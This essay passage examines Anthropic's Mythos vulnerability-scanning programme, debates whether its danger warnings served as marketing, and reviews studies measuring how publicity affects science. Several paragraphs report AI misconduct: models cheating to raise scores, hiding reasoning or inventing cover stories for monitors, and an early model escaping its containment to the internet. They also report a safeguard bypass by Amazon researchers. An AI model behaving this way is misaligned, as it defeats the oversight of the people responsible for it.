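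Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, the project's most persistent critic, set out to learn whether its claims were "overhyped or grounded in reality". His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public count of flaws in open-source software.

| Anthropic's count | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
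| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In two months Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them.

The count leaves out many flaws, however. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and accepted only part of the criticism. The public list covers what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear on it. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the whole list shows as fixed. Garrity himself noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched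 flaws while its detailed list showed 202, which he attributed to careless record-keeping.

His criticism of the severity ratings is harder to answer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had published a similar finding in May, when outside security firms confirmed 62.4% of the ratings they checked. At that rate, the open-source scan would still have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so "thousands" was probably fair, although the model's own ratings inflated the number.

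Some of the reports were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. He and his tools had examined 34 by early November, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six described real but minor ones. The 45 reports came from a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic introduced it because its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

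The shortage of fixes is weak evidence that the model is harmless. If a model finds flaws in minutes and people need weeks to repair them, an attacker with the same model has many unrepaired flaws to exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. The small number of attacks is also a poor guide to what criminals would have done with Mythos, since they did not have it. The figures are better evidence of how much good the programme did, which for open-source software so far seems to be less than the April announcement led people to expect.

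### Whether Anthropic had enough computers

Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. According to The Information, its sales had more than doubled in the first two months of the year, to an annual rate of $19 billion, and its servers could not keep up. Anthropic's accidentally published draft post called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" and "very expensive". A blogger who signs as Victoria quotes another passage from the draft, saying the company was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The blog is obscure, but the passage fits what The Information quotes. If the passage is accurate, Anthropic had written down a commercial reason for delay before it announced a safety reason.

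The June releases help to separate the two reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, a shortage of computers and the model's danger. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both are the same underlying model and have the same price, less than half that of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has safeguards that send risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Because the two cost the same to run, a shortage of computers can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and restricted the other, and only the danger, or the appearance of danger, can.

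Cost may still have influenced the timing, since general release had to wait for a cheaper model. Capacity was tight even then. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had the capacity. Anthropic was also renting all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The shortage probably made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious in April, because it could not have served many more customers anyway. But a company that is only short of computers can raise its prices or limit use, and Anthropic did both in June without announcing that the model was dangerous.

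### The evidence for marketing

The quick release looks worse for Anthropic. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released one with safeguards it considered strong enough. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering just over a week before the release. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Anthropic called such models too dangerous to release only while that suited its interests.

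Anthropic had said in April that it meant to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the release did not break a promise. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, though a company in a hurry to sell its best model would have done the same. It also set the safeguards to refuse many harmless requests, which annoys paying customers and would be a strange choice if the safeguards were purely for show. According to Anthropic, US government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

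The marketing explanation is weakest on the April evidence. A company that wanted only a frightening story could have told one without naming flaws that other people could check, publishing hashes it could later be held to, or keeping a public list from which its critics now take their figures. Most likely, Anthropic thought the model was dangerous, had little capacity to sell it widely, and knew the announcement would attract attention. None of these tests can show how much each consideration influenced the decision.

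### Who reacted, and how

The most clearly defensive response came from people without access to the model. Anthropic says that Glasswing spurred many other organisations to search their own code with AI models already on sale. It reports that businesses used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic is the only source for this figure, and it was selling them the model. Anyone who acted on the news alone was responding to publicity, because the announcement gave them no new tool.

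Banks had mixed reasons for their interest in Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, got access to the model. One partner bank, which Anthropic does not name, used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, a benefit that had little to do with the publicity. The US Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies took part in Anthropic's discussions with the government over an executive order on AI innovation and security, which came out on 2 June. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments disagreed about Mythos but thought they needed independent verification of the claims, which Britain's AI Security Institute supplied. Claims of danger are not usually tested this way within weeks, and this was probably the most useful result of the attention.

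Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, and DW reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users had Fable 5 back the next day.

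Anthropic then argued that the danger was ordinary. It tested several weaker models, including some of its rivals', and reported that they could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. This doesn't contradict what it said in April, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked most of what made Mythos unusual. But the company had spent two months telling officials that models like this could threaten national security. The immediate cause of the controls was the Amazon report, which had technical content, but the speed of the response, three days after release, is easier to understand if officials were already afraid of such models.

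Only some of the controls look defensive. Anthropic agreed afterwards to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, share information about misuse, and contribute staff and computing to joint research. These are precautions, but a ban based on nationality is closer to protecting a strategic asset. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had encouraged this way of thinking in its April announcement, which cited the new hacking skills as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt similarly combined a warning with a call to get ahead.

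Rival laboratories also restricted their models, though it isn't clear that they were following Anthropic. By June OpenAI was giving only vetted researchers, companies and government partners unrestricted access to its models for hacking. It also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but at the government's request. That month it announced Project Daybreak, a software repair scheme similar to Glasswing. These measures are defensive, but they also let a company show that it has a model worth restricting. The repairs may prove the harder part. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models, one from each company, rarely produced a complete fix without breaking something else when tested on six serious flaws.

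The money that followed far exceeded that in any earlier case. On 28 May Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares, including an extra allotment for the banks that ran it. At $83 a share, that comes to about $93.5 billion. Much of that money will presumably go to computers and stronger models, so if the publicity attracted it, the publicity also contributed to the AI race.

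It is unclear whether the announcement attracted investment. Anthropic's sales had more than doubled in two months before the public heard of Mythos, and investors who wanted a share of that growth had reason to invest without the warning. The announcement may have convinced some of them that Anthropic had the best model, but publishing test scores without a warning could have done the same, so even this effect is partly due to the model itself.

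### Compared with GPT-2

The Decoder and Fortune both wrote that Anthropic had deemed Mythos "too dangerous to release", repeating the phrase the press had used about GPT-2 in 2019. The Glasswing announcement does not contain those words, and OpenAI never used them about GPT-2. Anthropic's evidence was much stronger than OpenAI's had been. OpenAI had hand-picked samples of text and a list of possible misuses, whereas Anthropic had software flaws that the software's owners had confirmed and repaired, and a government body tested the model independently. OpenAI's warnings reached the public through the press, and readers could do little except be more sceptical. Anthropic also sought headlines, but it gave the model to companies that could fix the software it might be used to attack. OpenAI released something comparable after nine months, and Anthropic did so after nine weeks, with safeguards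 that OpenAI had not attempted. GPT-2 attracted students who copied it, while Mythos led the US government to intervene.

### Danger as a selling point

The developer Simon Willison said of Mythos that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution was warranted in this case. Others go further and argue that danger has become part of what AI companies sell. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". The article *Behold Mythos!* describes the June launch as following months of headlines that "teased" a model with extraordinary capabilities.

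The argument that safety warnings also advertise the product is unusually strong for a model that finds software flaws, because the same ability makes it both dangerous and useful. If a program can break into any browser, a browser's maker will want to run it on its own code before somebody else does. Anthropic could hardly describe the threat honestly without also describing what its customers would be paying for. A warning that a model blackmails its users would not describe something customers want.

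Danger can help sell a product only if customers can count on being allowed to use it. The June controls came close to that limit, because Anthropic's customers could not use its two strongest models for nearly three weeks.

In November the warnings began to come from staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that the companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. They said that the models had become hard or impossible to control in internal tests, that they cheated to earn higher scores, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or inventing a cover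 story for whoever was monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

These accusations would be an odd form of advertising, since the sources were anonymous, were accusing their own employers, and in some cases proposed to stop making the product. They spoke in the week after Anthropic's shares began trading, when many employees presumably had a lot to lose. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

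Keeping a model inside a company, the remedy some of them favoured, does not remove all of the risk. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April announcement. During internal use, an early version escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, reached the internet, and posted details of how it had done so on public websites.

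Axios published the report under two headlines. The one for search engines and social media said employees feared the models were "too unsafe to release", which is what the sources had described. The one at the top of the article called the models "too powerful to ever release", which an investor could read as good news.

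## How researchers measure the effect of attention

Axios published its report on the employees' fears under two headlines, one alarming and one almost flattering. If it had randomly assigned each reader one headline, comparing what the two groups did next would have measured the effect of the wording. But many of the people who saw the second headline had already clicked on the first, so the groups differed from the start.

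Scientific papers that get more attention also collect more citations (references in later papers), but an important paper would probably get both anyway. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, call this explanation "good papers are good". To separate the effect of attention from the effect of quality, researchers need something that changes how many people see a paper without changing the paper.

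### A newspaper strike and the order of a list

A strike stopped the New York Times from selling copies between August and November 1978, but the paper kept producing a reduced edition for the record. The sociologist David Phillips and his collaborators used this to test whether newspaper coverage affects science. According to UCSD (1991), Phillips's university, they first compared 1979 New England Journal of Medicine articles that the Times had covered with others of the same type in the same issue. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

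Phillips concluded that coverage in the Times itself raised citations, and that journalists weren't just good at picking important research. During the strike, journalists still picked articles, but the public could not read what they wrote. If good picking explained the result, those articles should have had the same citation advantage, but Phillips concluded that they did not. However, a three-month strike yields few articles, and a small sample can easily miss a difference. The study also can't separate the effect of Times readers from that of people who heard the news second-hand, because Phillips thought many other news organisations followed the paper's lead.

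Researchers can also study accidents of list order, which happen more often. Physicists and computer scientists post new papers on arXiv, a server that announces each day's papers in the order they arrived. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, reconstructed the daily astrophysics lists from July 2002 to December 2005 and found that papers near the top later received more citations. He tested three explanations. Authors might hurry to claim the top place for their best work, readers might pay more attention to the top, or the daily deadline might suit the working hours of a region whose authors get more citations anyway. Dietrich ruled out the regional explanation and found that self-promotion played a part, but could not tell whether readers' attention did too.

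To isolate the effect of a paper's position in arXiv's daily list, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) picked out the papers that had come first by accident. Astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down, while those there by accident had a 44% advantage. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from position alone, even though each list lasts one day and citations build up over years. The estimate depends on how well one can tell accidental first places from carefully timed submissions.

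A sequel, *Last but not Least* (2010), found that papers near the end of the server's daily announcement also gained readers and citations. One of the server's pages shows the last five days of papers with the newest first, so its users read each day's list backwards. About 85% of the computer scientists who read the lists on the web used that page, compared with 75% of mathematicians. Authors have much less reason to aim for the end of a list than for the top, so self-promotion is a weaker explanation here.

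The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, announces its new working papers in a weekly email. Papers at the top of the email were about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations over the next two years. In response, the NBER's president told subscribers in September 2015 that each of the more than 23,000 copies would list the papers in its own random order, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*.

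These accidents are the cleanest evidence that attention matters to science, because they change how many people see a paper but nothing else. However, they involve very little attention. Nobody wrote a headline about the top paper in an astrophysics list, and its readers were specialists who would have seen the other papers by scrolling down.

### A difference-in-differences example

When no accident is available, researchers often compare how two groups changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a laboratory warns the public about technique A, a way of building AI agents, and says nothing about technique B, a similar one. The following figures are invented.

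| New papers per month (invented) | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Technique B | 30 | 45 | +15 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the warning with 30 extra papers a month. But papers on B also increased by 15, and presumably the same general enthusiasm for AI would have added 15 to A. The estimate is therefore:

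effect = (70 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 15 papers a month

This assumes that A and B would have grown in parallel without the warning. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether A and B grew in parallel before the warning. If A had already been growing faster than B for a year, most of the 15 might be a continuation of that trend.

The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in percentages or in numbers of papers. B grew by half. If A would also have grown by half without the warning, it would have reached 60 papers, and the effect is 10 papers rather than 15. Both methods are defensible, so researchers who publish only one estimate can choose the one they prefer.

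The warning may also affect the comparison group. Suppose that five authors a month who would have written about B switched to A because of the warning. Without it, B would have reached 50, a rise of 20, and A would have risen by the same amount to 60. The true effect on A is then 10 papers a month, but half of those are papers B lost, so the field as a whole gained five. For anyone worried about the speed of AI, the five matter much more than the 15, but the standard calculation gives only the 15.

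Even a correct estimate of 15 papers would reflect the effect of everything the laboratory published, not only the warning. If the warning came with a new method, some of those 15 papers used the method, which might have been just as useful without any publicity.

### AI papers that famous accounts shared

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied a version of this method to AI research. They studied two Twitter (now X) users, known there as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share other people's new AI papers with large audiences, usually within days of the papers' release. They matched 6,890 papers that AK had shared, and 955 that Komatsuzaki had shared, with papers that neither had shared. The papers in each pair came from the same conference or journal in the same year, covered similar topics, and had authors of similar standing.

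Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The paper's summary reports that shared papers had two to three times as many citations, which is accurate for Komatsuzaki but too high for AK, whose papers had about 1.7 times as many.

Matching can't rule out that AK and Komatsuzaki have good taste. The researchers therefore looked for something that taste would affect and a tweet would not, and chose the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They classed each paper as highly cited or not, and as highly scored or not, and calculated:

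effect = average(Y − N) for shared papers − average(Y − N) for the others

If shared papers are simply better, they should be highly cited more often and also get high review scores more often. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the part due to quality. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The correction made the estimates smaller, but they all stayed above zero.

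The result depends heavily on whether review scores capture what the two influencers look for. A paper that releases a useful dataset may get ordinary review scores and still attract hundreds of citations, and someone who reads new papers all day would probably spot it. The researchers also had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. They matched papers partly by conference, but most of the tweets came out before the conferences had made their decisions, so the publicity could have partly influenced which conference accepted a paper. The study shows that fame on Twitter and later citations are strongly correlated in AI, and it makes some direct effect likely, but the size of that effect is much less certain.

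### Trials that chose the papers at random

Randomly choosing which papers to tweet about prevents scientists' taste from affecting the comparison. Branch and ten other scientists, who averaged about 15,000 Twitter followers when they started, did this for three years. Each picked a life sciences journal. Every month a random-number generator selected five of its new articles, and the scientist tweeted about one and not the other four. In all, they tweeted about 110 papers and did not tweet about 440.

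On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the control articles. Three years later, the tweeted articles still had about twice as many tweets, but only 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another. To test whether chance could explain the citation gaps, Branch and colleagues shuffled the labels "tweeted" and "control" within each set of five articles 100,000 times. The gap was at least as large in 26% of shuffles for the first database and 16% for the second, so they could not rule out chance.

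Other trials reached different verdicts, which Branch and colleagues review.

| Papers from | Size of trial | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130, half promoted | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years; not significant |
| European cardiology journals | 694, half promoted | Tweets, with a day's free access | 12% more; disputed |
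| Chest and heart surgery journals | Four papers tweeted a day | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rise of 3.1 against 0.7 in a year; disputed |
| *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal | 24 promoted, 24 not | Press releases, graphics, social media, Wikipedia and more | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
| Eleven life-science journals (Branch and colleagues) | 110 promoted, 440 not | One tweet by a scientist with many followers | 7% to 12% more; not significant |

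The trials' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the first trial, 4.11 is about 13% more than 3.65, so every estimate except the surgery trial's lies between 7% and 19%. The researchers disagreed mainly about whether a gain of that size could be due to chance.

With samples this small, chance could usually explain the result. *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, criticises the cardiology trial for this. It calculates that detecting a difference of one citation per paper would take 6,693 papers. The trial had 694, which gave it only a 15% chance of detecting a difference that size. Such a small trial is also likely to exaggerate any effect it does find, because only an overestimate will look significant. The cardiologists' preliminary report in 2020 put the gain at 43%, but their final report put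 it at 12%. The free access may also have contributed to the gain, and another analysis found that the 12% was not significant after allowing for how unevenly citations are distributed.

The surgery result is the outlier. An outsider who reanalysed it found no benefit, and the surgeons stood by their work.

Branch and colleagues concluded that the scientific literature seems resilient to attention gaming on social media. That goes further than their evidence, since by their own estimate they would have needed between 330 and 770 tweeted papers to detect gains as small as the ones they saw. A modest effect, perhaps around 10%, fits most of these trials about as well as no effect does. Either is far smaller than the gap between the AI papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared and those they didn't. Sharing may have caused part of that gap, because AI researchers use Twitter heavily and follow those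 two accounts to find papers, whereas a biologist's followers include many people who will never write a paper. The average experimental tweet brought 18 clicks to the paper. Still, most of the gap is very likely due to selection.

### Jobs and choice of subject

Citations are easy to count, but they are a small part of what publicity might change. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied hiring in *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*. In late 2022 they posted tweets by 519 economists seeking academic jobs, each about the candidate's main paper. They then asked 80 well-known economists to repost a random selection of the tweets with a comment, matching each candidate with someone who worked on a similar subject.

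The chosen tweets got 441% more views. Candidates whose tweets were chosen received about one more campus visit invitation than the others, who averaged 5.4. Women whose tweets were chosen also received 0.9 more job offers than other women, who averaged three. The researchers compare the extra invitation to the advantage of having a paper published or close to publication. About a fifth of the candidates didn't answer the follow-up survey, and the rest reported their own results.

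This is good evidence that attention can move people into jobs, the channel that mattered most for DeepMind and OpenAI. But the reposts were also a kind of endorsement. *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that a recruiter who sees a repost also learns that the candidate's research is close to a particular professor's. Critics also objected that an interview slot given to one candidate is taken from another. If so, part of the measured gain reflects a loss to the control group, as with the authors who switched from technique B. Qiu and colleagues reply that the number of jobs filled isn't fixed, because many positions go unfilled each year while qualified people fail to find one.

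Attention also seems to affect what researchers study. *#Science* (Schwarz and Streyczek, 2025), a preliminary draft, traces the careers of about 17,000 economists and compares those who joined Twitter with those who didn't. Because the two groups probably differ in other ways, the study uses differences in how many of the economists' graduate school peers were in fields that later took to Twitter. Economists with many such peers were more likely to join, for reasons unrelated to their own work.

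Economists who used Twitter published about one extra paper every 2.2 years, though each paper received slightly fewer citations. They also moved towards subjects prominent there, such as Covid-19, cryptocurrency and Donald Trump, and their work came to resemble that of other users. The result assumes that classmates' fields affect an economist's research only through Twitter, which is debatable, since classmates talk to each other. If the assumption holds, this is the closest thing to a measurement of how salience changes a field's direction. However, it measures the effect of years of exposure to a whole platform, which is much more exposure than one alarming paper provides.

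### How much an author's name is worth

Prestige is easier to test than publicity, because a researcher can change the name on a paper without changing its text. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a finance paper by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, his former doctoral student, had 42. The team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

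*Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review the paper, against 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. To make the groups of reviewers comparable, the experimenters then randomly assigned the people who had agreed without seeing a name to judge one of the three versions. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

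Fame made people somewhat more willing to read the paper, but it had a much larger effect on their verdicts. Smith did better than an anonymous author, and Inoua did worse.

Some signs of status have less effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the authors came from a prestigious university or country. They found only weak evidence that this affected the ratings. A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and an abstract leaves less room for a generous reading than a whole paper does. Together the two experiments suggest that a safety warning would gain more from a famous signatory than from a prestigious affiliation, though neither experiment involved warnings or the public.

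### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and job losses, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

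The catastrophe headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the next experiment found no such effect. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

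Hoes and Gilardi therefore found little support for the idea that warnings of extinction crowd out other worries. Unlike the survey at the Harvard talk, they had a control group and participants who had not chosen to hear about extinction. But the shift they measured, a quarter of a point just after participants read five headlines, is small and may not last. They also first asked whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, which mixes up how powerful people think AI is with how dangerous they expect it to be. They separated the two questions in later experiments. The distinction matters for criti-hype because Vinsel's complaint is that warnings persuade people that AI is powerful.

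The catastrophe group and the benefits group also read about different things AI might do, so a difference between them could come from the facts or from the framing. To isolate the framing, researchers would need to give people two honest accounts of the same AI result. For example, half of a group of investors would read that a model had found thousands of software flaws and that its makers considered this dangerous. The other half would read the same account without the statement about danger. All of them would then say how much they would invest in the company. None of the experiments described above did this with investors, engineers or students choosing a career, the people most likely to speed AI up.

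### Following an AI release

Companies and researchers usually can't randomize whether a model is released with a warning, so outsiders have to estimate the warning's effect from whatever evidence the release leaves.

| What one can track | How soon it responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Hours | Published figures are usually relative, and a search may mean alarm, curiosity or homework |
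| Copies of code and models | Days | Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and a withheld model leaves nothing to copy |
| New papers on the subject | Months | Authors relabel work they had already started |
| Citations | Months to years | Researchers cite a famous paper out of habit, or to disagree with it |
| Job moves | Months to years | People move for several reasons and rarely write them down |
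| Funding | Months | Investors often start talking to a company long before the deal |
| Share prices | Minutes | Many AI companies have no publicly traded shares |

The measures that respond fastest are the least closely tied to the outcomes that matter. A spike in searches on the day of a headline shows that people noticed, but a large, brief rise in attention can lead to little lasting change, as happened with downloads in the tweeting trials. Money and jobs matter more, but they change later, after many other events that could also explain the change, as with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

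Paper counts also need to be adjusted for the growth of the field. The number of papers on adversarial examples rose while AI research as a whole was growing enormously, so the subject's share of all AI papers would be a better guide than the raw number. A comparison with a neighbouring subject would be better still. GPT-2 can be roughly compared in this way with its contemporaries Megatron-LM and CTRL. Ideally, researchers would run the same history several times with different publicity. Sociologists did this with songs in the Music Lab experiment, but it can't be done with a language model.

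Financial economists use a more exact tool, the event study. To judge whether an announcement changed a company's value, they first work out how its shares normally move with the market. Over perhaps a year of trading that ends before the announcement, they fit a line:

expected return = a + b × market return

The expected return on a company's shares is a + b × the market's return, where a return is the percentage change in price over a day, b measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and a is their expected return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return on the day of the announcement is the actual return minus the expected one. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises 1% that day, the expected return is 1.5%. If the shares rise 4%, the abnormal return is 2.5 percentage points. Whether that is unusual depends on how far the shares' returns differ from the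 expected ones on ordinary days. If they often differ by 2 points, a difference of 2.5 is unremarkable.

The method can also track searches, downloads or new papers week by week. The researcher estimates the difference from a comparison group separately for each week before and after the event. There should be no effect in the weeks before the event. If there is, something else was already affecting the outcome.

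An event study needs a clear moment at which people learned the news, and some AI announcements don't have one. OpenAI's embargo put the GPT-2 stories on the same day, which would suit an event study, but OpenAI had no traded shares. The April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to study because news of the model had leaked in March. Investors who believed the leak had already reacted, and a study that began on 7 April would miss their reaction. A longer window would capture it but would also include more unrelated news, which AI companies produce almost every week.

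Anthropic wasn't publicly traded in April either, though several of its launch partners were. A rise in their shares that day would be hard to interpret, because investors might have been reacting to the warning, to evidence that AI had become better at hacking, or to these companies having access to the model when their competitors did not. Averaging over many announcements can cancel out unrelated news, but it can't separate the effects of things that companies routinely announce together.

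A staged release can help separate the effect of the alarm and the published idea from the effect of the model itself. The alarm over GPT-2 came in February 2019, but the full model came out only in November. Interest that peaked in February would mostly be due to the alarm and the idea, while new projects that began in November would be due more to the model. The comparison is slightly flawed because a second announcement is less surprising than the first. Mythos has a similar pair of dates, April and June 2026, but its price and safeguards changed at the same time.

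Anthropic had no public share price until its stock market debut in November 2026. Its employees' warnings appeared just after that, so researchers did not have a year of normal prices to show how the shares moved on an ordinary day.

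## Whether the attention would have come anyway

Even an accurate count of the people a publication attracted would overstate its effect if most of them would have come anyway. The usual argument about replaceability starts from technical results. If one laboratory publishes a method in March that another would have published in September, everyone gets the method six months early, and after September the world is much as it would have been. Altman applied similar reasoning to a whole company in a 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that proposed an AI laboratory.

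For technical content, it is often true that someone else would have made the same discovery. Christiano recalls that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, was discovered independently more than once within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He thinks it did not catch on at the time because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Each discoverer was almost entirely replaceable, but knowing that would not have helped anyone predict when the field would notice the technique.

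There are several reasons to discount attention less than results for the chance that it would have come anyway. The next group to find something may be obscure, or may publish it without an alarming headline. Interest attracts more interest, and an organisation founded in a burst of excitement remains after the excitement passes. But journalists and investors who miss one story can usually find another, a crowded field gains little from each extra person, and early progress may use up easy improvements that somebody would have made later.

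### Counting the people who would have come later

Suppose that a warning about some kind of AI draws 100 researchers into working on it, and that one counts their work over the next 60 months. Without the warning, some of them would never have taken up the subject, and the others would have done so later. The extra work due to the warning is:

extra researcher-months = N × (q × T + (1 − q) × d)

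N is the number of people the warning attracted, T is the number of months counted, q is the share who would never have come without it, and d is how many months later the rest would have come. The figures below are invented.

| Would never have come | Delay for the rest | Calculation | Extra researcher-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 months | 20 × 60 + 80 × 12 | 2,160 |
| 2% | 3 months | 2 × 60 + 98 × 3 | 414 |

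Without any discount, the warning would get credit for 6,000 researcher-months. The true figure is 36% of that in the first row and 7% in the second. Nobody seems to have estimated q or d for a real AI warning, so people arguing about whether publicity matters may well be disagreeing about which row is more realistic.

The usual discount for technical results assumes that q is zero, because somebody else would soon have published the same method. But some people would never have come otherwise. In the first row, these 20 people do more than half of the extra work. Their share grows over time, because people who merely came early add nothing after the date when they would have arrived anyway. Over 120 months, the first row's total rises to 3,360 and the second row's to only 534.

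The formula also treats the 100 people as a fixed number, although newcomers recruit others. If each of the 20 persuaded one more person to join halfway through the five years, and those recruits would never otherwise have come, they would add another 600 months. Founding an organisation does this on a larger scale. DeepMind's existence, for example, helped to bring about OpenAI, an effect that lasted more than a few months.

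However, some of the extra months would have gone into AI research anyway. If that is true of three quarters of the 2,160, AI gains only 540 months, and the other 1,620 change subject. A move from one kind of language model to another matters little to the overall speed of AI, but a move between safety and capabilities could matter more than a small change in the total. Al-Qaeda's turn to biological weapons was probably a similar change of direction.

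### Whether the next discoverer would get a hearing

Scientists who finish the same work at nearly the same time offer a way to test how replaceable a publication is. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams working out three-dimensional protein structures. Journals require these teams to put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a paper comes out. The archive hides each entry until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later, so Hill and Stein could find cases where two teams had finished the same structure without being able to see each other's results. They counted 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

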